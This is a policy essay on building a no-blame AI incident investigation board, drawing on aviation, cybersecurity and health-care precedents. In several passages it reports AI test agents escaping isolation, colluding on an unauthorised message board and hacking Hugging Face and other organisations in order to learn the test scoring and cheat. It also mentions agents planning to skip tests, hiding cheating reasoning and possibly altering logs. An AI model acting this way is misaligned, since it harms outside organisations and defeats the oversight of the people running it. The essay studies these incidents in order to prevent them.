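# Separating AI incident investigation from regulation, enforcement and liability

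## What a no-blame investigation is, and who investigates AI incidents now

The only purpose of a no-blame investigation is to find out why something went wrong and prevent it from happening again. The investigators don't assign fault or decide who should pay. Air accident investigators have worked this way for decades. In 2026, AI systems under test at several companies broke into other organisations' computers. The US Congress then considered whether serious AI failures need the same kind of inquiry, run by a public body separate from regulators, prosecutors and courts.

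After a serious failure, somebody has to explain it. There may be three other jobs: changing the rules to make a repeat less likely, punishing any breach of the existing rules, and compensating the people harmed.

After a plane crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) works out why it happened. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry, changes the rules if necessary and punishes breaches with civil penalties or action against a pilot's certificate. Prosecutors step in if they suspect a crime, and compensation comes from settlements and lawsuits. The FAA both makes and enforces the rules, as regulators usually do, but the NTSB investigates separately.

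### Aviation's purpose clause and the NTSB

The principle is set out in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation. The annex, which the United Nations agency ICAO maintains, contains the standards for investigating accidents. Under paragraph 3.1, which appears in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations* (2022), the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents and incidents, and "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability." Under the scope note of ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015), any judicial or administrative proceedings to apportion blame must also be separate from the investigation. A UK order of 2000 has almost the same purpose clause, under the heading *Purpose of the investigation of accidents and incidents*.

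The clause limits what the investigators are for. It doesn't forbid anyone else to blame, sue or prosecute over the same crash.

In the United States, the NTSB works on the same principle. The U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation* requires the board to establish the facts, circumstances and "cause or probable cause" of the accidents it covers. Other federal agencies may take part in the inquiry but not in the decision about probable cause. The board's own rules (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022) define its investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties" and state that their purpose is not to determine rights, liabilities or blame.

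The board still has strong investigative powers. Its staff can enter the site, take away wreckage and records, question anyone with relevant knowledge and issue subpoenas that a federal court will enforce. The board alone decides how and when to test the evidence. Its inquiries normally take priority over those of other federal agencies, except when a crime is suspected. It must publish its reports free online and explain to Congress why any report is unfinished two years after the accident.

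The NTSB can make recommendations, but it cannot write safety rules or fine an airline for breaking them. Aero Corner's *What Is the NTSB?* gives the usual reason, which is that the investigating agency may have to criticise the agencies that do have those powers. For example, a board that wrote the rules on de-icing would be a poor judge of whether a bad de-icing rule had caused a crash.

### Cause and fault

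In accident investigation, "probable cause" means the board's conclusion about what led to the event, and the board may name more than one cause. The term may confuse lawyers, because in US criminal law it means the grounds police need for an arrest or a search.

Such a conclusion differs from a finding of fault. Suppose a company tests an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own, using software tools) in a closed environment, and the agent gets out and damages another firm's records. An investigation board might conclude that the test environment left a network route open, while a court might conclude that the company was negligent in leaving it open.

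To support its conclusion, the board needs to show that the route existed, that the agent used it, and that closing it would probably have prevented the damage. These findings lead fairly directly to a recommendation to check for open routes before each test. It hardly matters for this purpose whether anyone at the company could have known about the route.

Fault matters a great deal in court. In a typical negligence claim, the injured firm has to show that the company owed it a duty of care, that a reasonably careful developer would have found and closed the route, that this company did not, and that the damage resulted. The evidence therefore focuses more on who knew what, what other developers do, and what precautions would have cost.

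Cause and fault can each occur without the other. If the route came from an undiscovered defect in bought-in software, the company may have caused the damage without being at fault. If the company had also failed to keep a log required by law, but the log would have made no difference to the damage, it would be at fault for the missing log without that fault having caused the damage. A regulator might fine the company for the missing log, while an investigation board would treat it mainly as an obstacle to the investigation.

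But they also overlap, which makes the distinction harder to maintain. A negligence claimant has to prove causation, among other things, so a board that establishes it has done part of the claimant's work, whatever the board's stated purpose. Good investigators also ask why nobody noticed the open route, and the answer may well be that an engineer skipped a check because the schedule was tight. That is still a statement about causes, but most readers will also take it as blaming the engineer.

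### Who investigates AI incidents now

The best-documented AI case so far is the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing its models' hacking ability under reduced safeguards. It intended the agents to work in isolation from each other and from the internet, but they communicated with each other and got online. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them then took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it.

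The attack on Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, and agents continued to break into OpenAI's own research systems until 19 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and made that public the next day, as it recounts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI was also the first to investigate its own part in the incident. It brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, and on 26 August it published a technical report, which ran to 37 pages according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Some of the report's findings are the kind one would want from a safety board. For instance, OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on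 the message board. Agents that were stuck and had no good way to give up looked for other ways to win, a causal finding that anyone who designs such tests can use.

The same material shows how quickly explaining a cause turns into assigning fault. By OpenAI's account, an internal team had noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but its significance was not apparent to the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) opened with the statement that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs". It is plausible to read the events either as a failure to pass information on within the company, as OpenAI described them, or as a failure of duty, or something close to one, as Axios reported them.

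A more basic weakness of self-investigation is that the developer decides what to look for and whom to tell. Rep. Lieu's office's *AI models are escaping their cages* describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed its own security tests after OpenAI's disclosure and found three cases since April in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside companies. In June, OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government statistics portal. OpenAI learned of the breach in August, but Australia's prime minister said his government heard of it only on 10 September, through a general email inbox (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*).

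Developers sometimes invite outsiders to investigate, and METR's inquiry is the fullest example. On 29 July, METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, agreed with OpenAI on seven questions. These were which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. It also set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the later compromise of its own systems.

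The parties also agreed that METR would not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, or whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. METR blamed nobody, but it did not conduct a no-blame investigation in aviation's sense. A board working under the Annex 13 clause would treat most of the excluded questions as central, because they bear on prevention.

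The three investigators had generous access in some ways, but all of it depended on OpenAI. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, spoke in some depth with nine researchers and reviewed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or run the main model involved. The visit was originally planned for two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice. After METR pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set, which substantially changed the report. METR fairly praised OpenAI for this cooperation, though an NTSB investigator in the same position could have used a subpoena.

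OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. METR stated that, except where its report noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, so the limits on scope mattered more. METR took no fee but accepted computing credits it valued at roughly $400,000. Its investigators knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate the next serious incident, and they acknowledged that this affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and nothing in the report suggests they shouldn't. But an investigator who depends on being asked back has a reason to be tactful that is unrelated to safety. A commenter on the LessWrong post of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* asked instead for "NTSB-level access and editorial independence", required by law if companies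 would not volunteer it.

The terms of outside reviews vary by company. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as its own employees for safety reviews. Yet in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which concerned the pace of research rather than any incident, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and share its main conclusions, but readers could not check those conclusions against the redacted evidence.

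State attorneys general have responded to the July incident with powers they already had. The European Union has an AI Office and mandatory incident reporting, which OpenAI has already used in another case, but the United States has no equivalent federal statute, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*. Fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI in early August to preserve its records (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*), and Delaware's Department of Justice later subpoenaed the company (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). These offices can compel evidence, but they use it to find breaches of the law, and the outsiders who were looking for causes had no power to compel it. In aviation, the NTSB investigates causes and can compel evidence. No one investigating the July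 incident had both that job and that power.

Legislators have also asked for explanations. Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions to answer by 1 October, according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Senator Richard Blumenthal's separate letter covered, among other things, the restrictions on independent investigators, according to midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Hawley chaired a hearing on 30 September, which Altman declined to attend.

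All four jobs came up at that one hearing, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). METR's president, Chris Painter, explained what the agents had done. Other witnesses proposed new safeguards. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, discussed why criminal statutes that depend on intent fit autonomous systems badly, and urged lawmakers to consider strict liability (liability without proof of carelessness) for the most serious harms. Hawley argued for compensation, saying "if you break it, you pay for it." This mixture is proper for a legislature, which may have to write law on all of these subjects, but it makes a hearing a poor setting for an engineer to describe a mistake.

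### Which jobs can one body do?

Anyone drafting a statute for an AI investigation board has to decide which of the four jobs one body may combine. Most regulators already make rules and punish breaches. A board that both explained incidents and made rules would have to judge its own rules after the next incident, though knowing the cause would help it write the remedy. In aviation, the clearest separation is between explaining and punishing, and Senator Ed Markey's September 2026 bill for a federal board on AI-driven hacks would also keep those two jobs apart. Compensation seems the easiest job to leave to the courts, but a published finding of cause is useful to anyone who sues.

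Even the NTSB does more than investigate. By its own account, it also hears appeals against the FAA's civil penalties and against enforcement action on aviation certificates. This means it can rule on whether the FAA was right to punish a pilot, although it may not punish one itself. Anyone drafting a proposal for an AI investigator modelled on the NTSB has to decide whether to include a similar appeals role.

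## Whether legal protection makes people tell investigators more

The main argument for keeping investigators apart from regulators, prosecutors and courts is that people will tell investigators more. An engineer who skipped a check may admit it to a board that only wants to know why the check was so easy to skip, but has good reason to keep quiet if the board will pass the admission to an employer, a prosecutor or the other side in a lawsuit. Companies face a similar choice, usually on lawyers' advice. A good deal of aviation law rests on this argument, but the evidence for it is patchy, and very little of that evidence concerns AI.

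### A simple model of disclosure

Suppose a company has to decide whether to tell investigators a damaging fact about an incident. Let L be the liability it would face over the fact, and p the chance that disclosure leads to that liability. The expected cost of disclosing is then pL. If the company conceals the fact, there is a chance, q, that it emerges anyway and leads to liability, in which case the company also pays a penalty, S, for the concealment. The expected cost of concealing is therefore q(L + S). A company that cares only about expected cost will disclose when pL is less than q(L + S).

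If the liability is $100 million, the concealment penalty is $50 million, p = 0.5 and q = 0.2, disclosure costs an average of 0.5 × 100 = $50 million and concealment costs an average of 0.2 × (100 + 50) = $30 million, so the company conceals. The table shows how the choice changes with p and q. All the figures are invented for illustration.

| Situation | p | q | Cost of disclosing | Cost of concealing | Cheaper choice |
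|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0.2 | $50m | $30m | Conceal |
| Legal protection halves p | 0.25 | 0.2 | $25m | $30m | Disclose |
| Compulsory logs and subpoenas double q | 0.5 | 0.4 | $50m | $60m | Disclose |
| Both reforms together | 0.25 | 0.4 | $25m | $60m | Disclose |
| Legal protection halves both p and q | 0.25 | 0.1 | $25m | $15m | Conceal |

A safe space, meaning legal protection for what people tell investigators, lowers p, while rules that make companies keep logs, backed by subpoenas, raise q. Either can be enough alone, so the case for protection is weaker wherever investigators can find the facts without help. Small changes may achieve nothing; for example, if q is 0.2, p has to fall below 0.3 before disclosure becomes cheaper than concealment, so the company would still stay silent if protection lowered p only to 0.4. A legislature that relied on the concealment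 penalty alone would have to raise it from $50 million to more than $150 million.

In the bottom row, the protection extends to the fact itself, so a claimant who discovers it independently also has trouble using it. This makes concealment safer as well as disclosure, and the company goes back to concealing. A statute meant to encourage candour should therefore protect the statement to investigators but let anyone use the underlying fact if they can prove it another way.

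It is harder to get people to disclose near misses. If only one engineer noticed that an agent had briefly reached the internet, q might be 0.02. Concealment would then cost $3 million on average, and disclosure would be cheaper only if p were below 0.03. A subpoena is little help when nobody knows there is anything to ask about. Investigators will hear of such events only if the protection is nearly complete, or if people have some reason to report other than avoiding liability.

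People often have such reasons, but the model leaves them out, along with embarrassment, the work of filling in a form, and the possibility that lower liability makes companies less careful. It also assumes that the company already knows the damaging fact. A company that fears lawsuits may prefer not to find out, or not to write down what it finds.

### What happened in aviation

The most useful figures come from Denmark, where safety reports lost protection in 1997, when the country's freedom of information act forced the civil aviation authority to reveal their contents. Christensen, then the authority's director of quality and analysis, writes in *Learning from Incidents* (2007) that airlines complained and the accident investigators stopped sending the authority supplementary information. In 1998 the authority received half as many reports as in 1996. That comparison rests on two annual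 totals, but it fits the model well, since publicity had made reporting riskier.

In 2001 the Danish parliament unanimously changed the law to require air traffic controllers to report safety events and to protect them when they did. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), published by GAIN, an aviation network that promoted the sharing of safety information, describes the terms. Controllers could be punished for failing to report, but they could not be prosecuted or disciplined on the basis of a report they filed within 72 hours of the event. Breaching a report's confidentiality was also punishable. The immunity did not cover accidents, sabotage or negligence due to substance abuse.

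Danish controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the first year after it. Most of the increase came from kinds of event that controllers had hardly reported before. Losses of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, give a fairer comparison. Reports of these rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, which is still a large increase, at about threefold.

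Pilots' reports rose by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003). The authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002. Christensen put the running average at about 3,700 a year by March 2007, so the increase outlasted the launch publicity.

The totals don't show how much of this was due to legal protection, because the law made reporting compulsory, confidential and non-punitive at the same time. In the model's terms, it lowered p and raised S together. Naviair, the company that runs Danish air traffic control, also briefed its controllers at length, let them report electronically, set up a department with six investigators and told people who reported what had become of their reports. Any of this could have encouraged people to report.

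The Danish immunity also applied to individuals and excluded accidents. Denmark's experience is good evidence that controllers and pilots will report minor events when they have protection and a duty to report. An AI investigation board would usually be dealing with a company facing a large civil claim after a serious failure, and Denmark's experience is much weaker evidence that such a company would speak freely.

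The exclusions probably do little to reduce what people tell investigators. Under this approach, which aviation calls a just culture, people are punished for gross negligence and deliberate wrongdoing but not for honest mistakes. In his foreword to GAIN's report, the psychologist James Reason estimated that only around 10% of the actions that contribute to bad events are culpable. If that is roughly right, a board can refuse to protect the worst conduct and still protect most of the people it needs to hear from.

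None of the Danish figures shows that the law reduced accidents. The best Danish example of how the additional reports may have made flying safer concerns runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway when it should not be. Reports led the authority to run a safety campaign in autumn 2002, and its analysis traced the problem mainly to leisure flying at one airport with a complicated layout and many training flights. Christensen gives 23 incursions in private aviation for 2002, then 52, 31, 18 and 9 in the following years. The reports clearly helped the authority find the problem, but the figures do not establish that they caused the later decline. There was no comparison group, the counts depended on people reporting, and fewer training flights at that airport could have had much the same effect.

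Counts of reports are a poor measure of safety. GAIN warned that a lack of reports does not show that an operation is safe, and that a rise in reports does not show that it has become more dangerous. The counts may also be incomplete. *The European Single Sky Needs High Quality, Simple Incident Reporting* (Brooker, 2006) described the reporting of air traffic incidents in Europe as "known to be patchy". Safety can also improve while reporting does not. In the years after the collisions at Milan Linate in 2001 and Überlingen in 2002, Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic management, found improvement in every respect except incident reporting and data sharing. FlightGlobal reported that Eurocontrol attributed the poor reporting to the lack of just-culture protection in most European states. This supports the view that protection affects reporting. It also suggests that much safety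 work can go ahead without protection, although part of the improvement Eurocontrol measured was compliance with its own requirements.

The United States instead sends aviation safety reports to a body with no power to punish. It created its first national reporting system, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), after an airliner hit high ground near Washington in December 1974, killing 92 people. NASA runs the system, although the FAA is the regulator. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and an FAA rule bars the FAA from using them for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes.

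The arrangement has lasted for decades, which suggests that people trust it, but its record with air traffic controllers is more mixed. Controllers could already use ASRS when the FAA, their employer, introduced a voluntary programme designed for them. Rosenkrans (2012), in *Voluntary Revelations*, reported that the new programme produced far more reports than controllers had filed before, and that these improved NASA's database. An independent recipient and a rule against enforcement had therefore not been enough to bring in those reports. Something about the new programme also mattered, perhaps its terms with the employer or its convenience. Again, the increase is in reports, and there is no matching estimate of accidents prevented.

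European law has since extended the Danish combination across the EU. A 2003 directive called for mandatory, confidential and non-punitive reporting, and Denmark needed only slight amendments to comply. EU Regulation 376/2014, which replaced the directive, combines mandatory and voluntary schemes with just-culture protection and compulsory removal of identifying details. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, cites the regulation as proof that a duty to report is compatible with non-punitive treatment of the reporter. The regulation does prove that a legislature can enact both, but not how many more reports the protection brings in, which would require comparing reporting with and without it.

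The hospital evidence is mostly about who reports incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting schemes in nine US industries. It describes an emergency-room study in which reports from doctors, nurses and other providers most often revealed new incidents, while patients, families and hospital risk managers helped identify others. That is a reason to open an AI reporting scheme to users and outside researchers as well as developers' staff. The study did not test the effect of legal protection, because it compared sources of reports rather than hospitals with different legal rules.

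A more suggestive figure in Wei and Heim's review comes from a study which estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft. Few pilots expect punishment for hitting a bird (in the model, L is small), and the damage is often hard to hide (q is large).

### Fear of lawsuits in cybersecurity

The nearest parallel to an AI company deciding what to reveal is a company that has been hacked. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) held 69 interviews between 2020 and 2022 with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and regulators about how hacked companies investigate. Each interview lasted 30 to 60 minutes.

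None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged the forensic firm to write a final report, and about half normally told it not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". Reports were more likely when the victim had good security and the attackers got in anyway. Several lawyers avoided reports when the company had been careless or expected a lawsuit, and one described findings "just so bad that you don't want to reduce that to writing". As a result, the incidents that others could learn the most from are the least documented.

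When investigators did write a report, lawyers helped shape it. A former investigator recalled spending two or three days arguing over whether he could call a server vulnerable. Lawyers often kept recommendations out of the report because, if a client adopted only three of nine and was attacked again, a claimant could use the list as strong evidence against it. Many lawyers thought it was enough to give the advice orally. Investigators disagreed, pointing out that staff leave and that reading out thousands of network addresses is impractical.

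The interviews are more informative because the law changed during this period. US law can shield from disclosure communications made to obtain legal advice (attorney-client privilege) and material prepared for expected litigation (work-product immunity). In 2020 a federal court refused to shield a forensic report on a breach at the bank Capital One, partly because the bank had given the report to its board and dozens of technical employees. A lawyer told Schwarcz and colleagues that about 75% of cases had a written report before the ruling, and that at least 75% now had none. This is one person's estimate, but it matches what the model predicts when p rises.

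Legal protection can also discourage people from sharing information. Under existing doctrines, a company has a stronger claim to secrecy if it tells fewer people and makes the inquiry look like legal work. Lawyers have therefore restricted who sees the findings, and some have preferred to hire forensic firms that had never worked with the client, even though this slowed the investigation. They have also refused to give written material to insurers, regulators and police, in case that waived the protection. A safe space would need to do the opposite and protect information because the company shared it with investigators. Congress has partly done this for cyberattacks. A 2022 statute requires operators of critical infrastructure to report certain incidents to the federal government and provides that reporting them does not waive privilege.

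Schwarcz and colleagues say that interviews cannot establish how common these practices are or what causes them. Lawyers may also stress confidentiality because it keeps them in charge of a profitable business. Courts rarely protect security audits carried out before an attack from disclosure, yet most interviewees doubted that this stopped companies from commissioning them, because the audits were worth more than the legal risk, though some lawyers toned down the alarming parts of the audits.

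Their proposed remedy uses both halves of the model. They would protect material produced during the response to an attack, whether or not a lawyer had supervised it, and require companies to disclose specific forensic evidence and analysis. With the figures used earlier, that moves the company to the row where disclosure costs $25 million and concealment costs $60 million. Disclosure would still cost less if those guesses were somewhat wrong.

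### Whether logs can replace candour

Investigators of AI incidents may need willing witnesses less than crash investigators do, because an AI agent works largely in text, while much of what a pilot saw and thought leaves no trace. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what developers should keep and give investigators on request: activity logs, system documentation and access, and details of the tools the agent used. The logs can include the agent's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. In one evaluation of an OpenAI agent, the chain of thought openly contained a plan to cheat by skipping tests, the kind of plan few human witnesses would disclose.

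If a statute requires these records and a board can subpoena them, q rises, and protection may be unnecessary. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack gives this objection some support. METR learned much of what it knew about the agents' aims from the agents' own messages and reasoning, and fuller data from OpenAI led it to change its report substantially. A power to demand the complete records at the start would have helped, however frank the staff were.

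But agents' logs cannot fully explain the same incident. An internal team at OpenAI had noticed signs of trouble weeks before the attack. The logs can show what the agents posted and perhaps who looked at it, but not why the warning went no further, whether anybody had argued for stopping the tests, or what pressure the team was under. Internal emails might help, but the cybersecurity interviews suggest that people write less once they expect a hostile reader. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside auditors should have governance records and staff interviews as well as technical access, because risk comes from a company's decisions as well as its models.

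Even the technical record can be incomplete or misleading. Pustozerova and colleagues, who drew on input from 23 experts, warn that a compromised agent may alter its own logs. The EU's AI Act requires certain logs to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short if an attacker gradually corrupts an agent's memory and nobody notices until later. The Act also does not specify what to record about the tools an agent calls or the tasks it delegates. A model's chain of thought can also mislead investigators. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which training that penalised models for thinking about cheating led them to hide it.

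Near misses are the most serious gap, because an investigator has to know that something happened before asking for the logs. A developer may run a great many tests, and an agent that finds an open route but doesn't use it harms nobody outside the company. Automated monitoring could catch some of these cases, but the board depends on someone choosing to mention the rest.

The objection therefore holds for what an agent did, but not for much of what people knew and decided. A drafter can reasonably compel disclosure of the machine records without offering anything in return, and reserve protection for human testimony and voluntary reports of near misses. This also takes less evidence away from claimants, provided the logs remain open to them.

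### What is known about AI companies

Researchers who study AI incident reporting often name liability as a barrier, but most of their evidence comes from other fields. Wei and Heim argue that learning and accountability require opposing designs, and that a voluntary scheme run by a regulator would fail if the prospect of fines deterred companies from reporting. They suggest separate systems for the two purposes. They rely on experience in older industries and earlier writing about it, and do not measure how AI developers respond to legal risk.

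The public databases of AI incidents are consistent with the worry. Wei and Heim report that most of the leading contributors to the AI Incident Database, which is voluntary, come from civil society, and Ezell and colleagues note that such databases usually lack sensitive material such as chains of thought. But a developer might hold back for reasons unrelated to lawsuits. It may want to protect its trade secrets or reputation, or see no benefit in contributing. Pustozerova and colleagues emphasise the fear of exposing intellectual property, which immunity from liability would not address, though a promise of confidentiality might. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing that would avoid leaving a gap in liability, but these mainly address the risks outsiders run when they examine a system and would not make it safer for a developer to admit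 its own mistakes.

The events of summer 2026 add a few cases, but none is a clean test. OpenAI promptly admitted its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack with no special legal protection, but the intrusion was already public and concealment would have been risky. Anthropic then disclosed its own cases. But Australia's government heard late about the breach of its statistics portal, which nobody had yet made public. The pattern roughly fits the idea that companies disclose more readily when the facts are likely to come out anyway. With so few cases, publicity or one badly addressed email could also explain it.

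A new statute could produce better evidence if its duties to report and keep logs took effect some months before its protections. The board could then see how much each had contributed, which was impossible in Denmark because the reform introduced everything at once. People would have to report without protection in those early months, so a legislature might prefer to vary the timing by type of event and start with the least serious ones.

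## Making the board independent of regulators, companies and the government of the day

A no-blame investigator sometimes has to report that the rules were inadequate, or that the regulator failed to apply them. If the investigator works for the regulator, the regulator's managers have reason to delay or soften the finding, and witnesses have reason to doubt that their statements will stay with the investigators. Similar problems arise if the board's members work for the companies it investigates, or if a minister or president can dismiss them for an unwelcome report.

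### When the regulator is among the causes

Suppose a regulator approves a method of isolating AI agents during tests. A developer follows the method exactly, and an agent escapes through a weakness in it. The most useful recommendation would be to change the method, but to make it, investigators inside the regulator would have to tell their own chief executive that the agency had approved something unsafe. They would be in much the same position if the regulator's inspectors had visited the developer a month earlier and missed the weakness.

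American aviation took decades to deal with this problem. The federal government began investigating air crashes in the 1920s. When the NTSB opened in 1967, it made its own decisions about causes, but it was part of the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the FAA. It depended on the department for money and administrative support.

In June 1972, the cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 opened in flight over Windsor, Ontario, and part of the cabin floor collapsed. The crew landed safely. The NTSB recommended changes to the door's locking system and vents to relieve the pressure on the floor. The FAA let the manufacturer ask airlines to modify the door voluntarily instead of ordering the changes. In March 1974, the cargo door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 failed near Paris, and all 346 people on board died. An honest account of that crash had to include the FAA's decision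 not to order the changes.

Congress made the NTSB a separate agency through the Independent Safety Board Act of 1974, which took effect in 1975. Congress found in the Act that the board's work could require it to criticise other agencies, and that no agency could do such work properly unless it was "totally separate and independent from any other department, bureau, commission, or agency".

The DC-10 case only partly supports separation, which makes it easier for a board to criticise a regulator but doesn't require the regulator to act on the criticism. The NTSB made the right recommendation in 1972 while it was still inside the Department of Transportation, and the FAA would have been just as free to reject it if the board had been outside the department.

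### The plan to move England's health investigator

The UK government recently argued for the opposite, putting investigators inside a regulator, in its plans for health care in England. In 2017 it set up a healthcare investigation branch, modelled on accident investigators in other industries, within an NHS body. A separate public body, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), replaced it in 2023. HSSIB investigates threats to patient safety without assigning blame. The regulator, the Care Quality Commission (CQC), inspects health and care providers and can prosecute them.

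In July 2025 a review by Dr Penny Dash recommended moving HSSIB's work into the CQC. The government agreed, and in May 2026 it put the change into its Health Bill. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026), a fact sheet published that month, said that investigations were producing many recommendations without tangible improvements. It also said that providers would pay more attention to recommendations from their regulator, and that the CQC's inspectors and the investigators would learn from each other. In the committee debate recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59* (2026), the health minister Karin Smyth added that patients faced more than 70 kinds of channel or organisation for giving feedback, and that HSSIB's isolation had made it less effective. The government also expected economies of scale.

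These arguments would apply to AI too. Few people can reconstruct what an advanced AI agent did and why, so a regulator and a separate board would compete to hire them. A regulator with its own investigators might also correct a bad rule within weeks, without waiting for another body's report.

The government recognised the danger to candour. It proposed an "internal wall", as the Nuffield Trust's *What does the Health Bill do* (2026) called it, to stop investigators passing protected material to the CQC's regulatory staff except where the law allowed it. But the same bill would have given the CQC up to five years, rather than three, to prosecute providers for some offences. A nurse deciding whether to admit a mistake might well have found it hard to trust this protection.

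The wall could control which documents the regulator saw, but it did not address how investigators could criticise the CQC while working for it. HSSIB's interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, told members of Parliament that a directorate of the CQC would find it "very difficult" to comment on how the CQC was managing safety, and she doubted that the directorate could make effective recommendations to the CQC.

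The CQC also objected, warning another parliamentary committee of a "conflict of interest", according to the charity Patient Safety Learning. Its regulatory arm might ask the High Court for confidential investigation material while its investigation arm opposed the request.

In the July debate the opposition's health spokeswoman, Caroline Johnson, challenged the claims about duplication and cost. She said that HSSIB had issued 56 recommendations, while some 30 public inquiries had produced 1,400, and that HSSIB's budget was much smaller than that of a single inquiry. These figures suggest that abolishing HSSIB would have done little to reduce the number of recommendations, though they don't show that its 56 made patients safer. Johnson also pointed out that, under the government's plans, the health secretary would choose the topics of "the vast majority" of investigations. Ministers already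 had the power to direct HSSIB but had seldom used it.

The government dropped the transfer in October 2026, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). On 22 October the Department of Health and Social Care updated its fact sheet to reflect proposals that preserve HSSIB's current status. The bill was still in the House of Lords in mid-November, according to UK Parliament's *Health Bill* (2026), so its final text was not settled.

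Because the merger never happened, nobody can compare reporting or safety before and after it. The stronger argument for separation is that a separate board can still get much of the shared expertise and speed that a merger promises. It can borrow specialists from the regulator, share its laboratories and send it urgent warnings before the final report is ready. If the investigators worked for the regulator, it would be much harder to find a way for them to criticise it freely. That is a good reason to pay for a separate body to investigate serious AI failures.

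A legislature that cannot afford a separate investigation body could at least put investigations under different people from those who run the regulator. One amendment to the Health Bill would have put them under an operationally independent committee, with most members from outside the regulator, the Care Quality Commission. However, the health secretary would have appointed the committee's chair, so it would have been less independent of the government than of the regulator.

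### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has tried to copy the NTSB for computer security. In May 2021, President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board within the Department of Homeland Security. By January 2024 it had 15 members from government agencies and private companies, all with other jobs, and it had no subpoena power. By then it had reviewed a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of open-source software, and the activities of a hacking group called Lapsus$, and was working on a review of cloud security.

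Three witnesses assessed the board at a hearing that month, recorded in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). Tarah Wheeler, who ran a security company, wanted an independent agency with full-time investigators. She said that if the NTSB worked like the cyber board, the head of the FAA, Boeing's chief pilot and Delta's chief revenue officer would investigate plane crashes. She thought the board's first two reports had settled for simple conclusions that everybody could accept, like a crash report that finds the pilot flew into the ground and advises pilots not to do so again.

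John Miller, speaking for the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents 80 technology companies, said its members disagreed about who should sit on the board. Some valued having industry representatives on it because security firms see attacks around the world that officials do not. Others worried that a few companies would get to judge their competitors.

Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, doubted that any board could avoid conflicts of interest entirely, because people with no connection to the systems under investigation would probably know too little about them. He proposed a core of full-time members, and substitutes with similar expertise to replace anyone who had to step aside.

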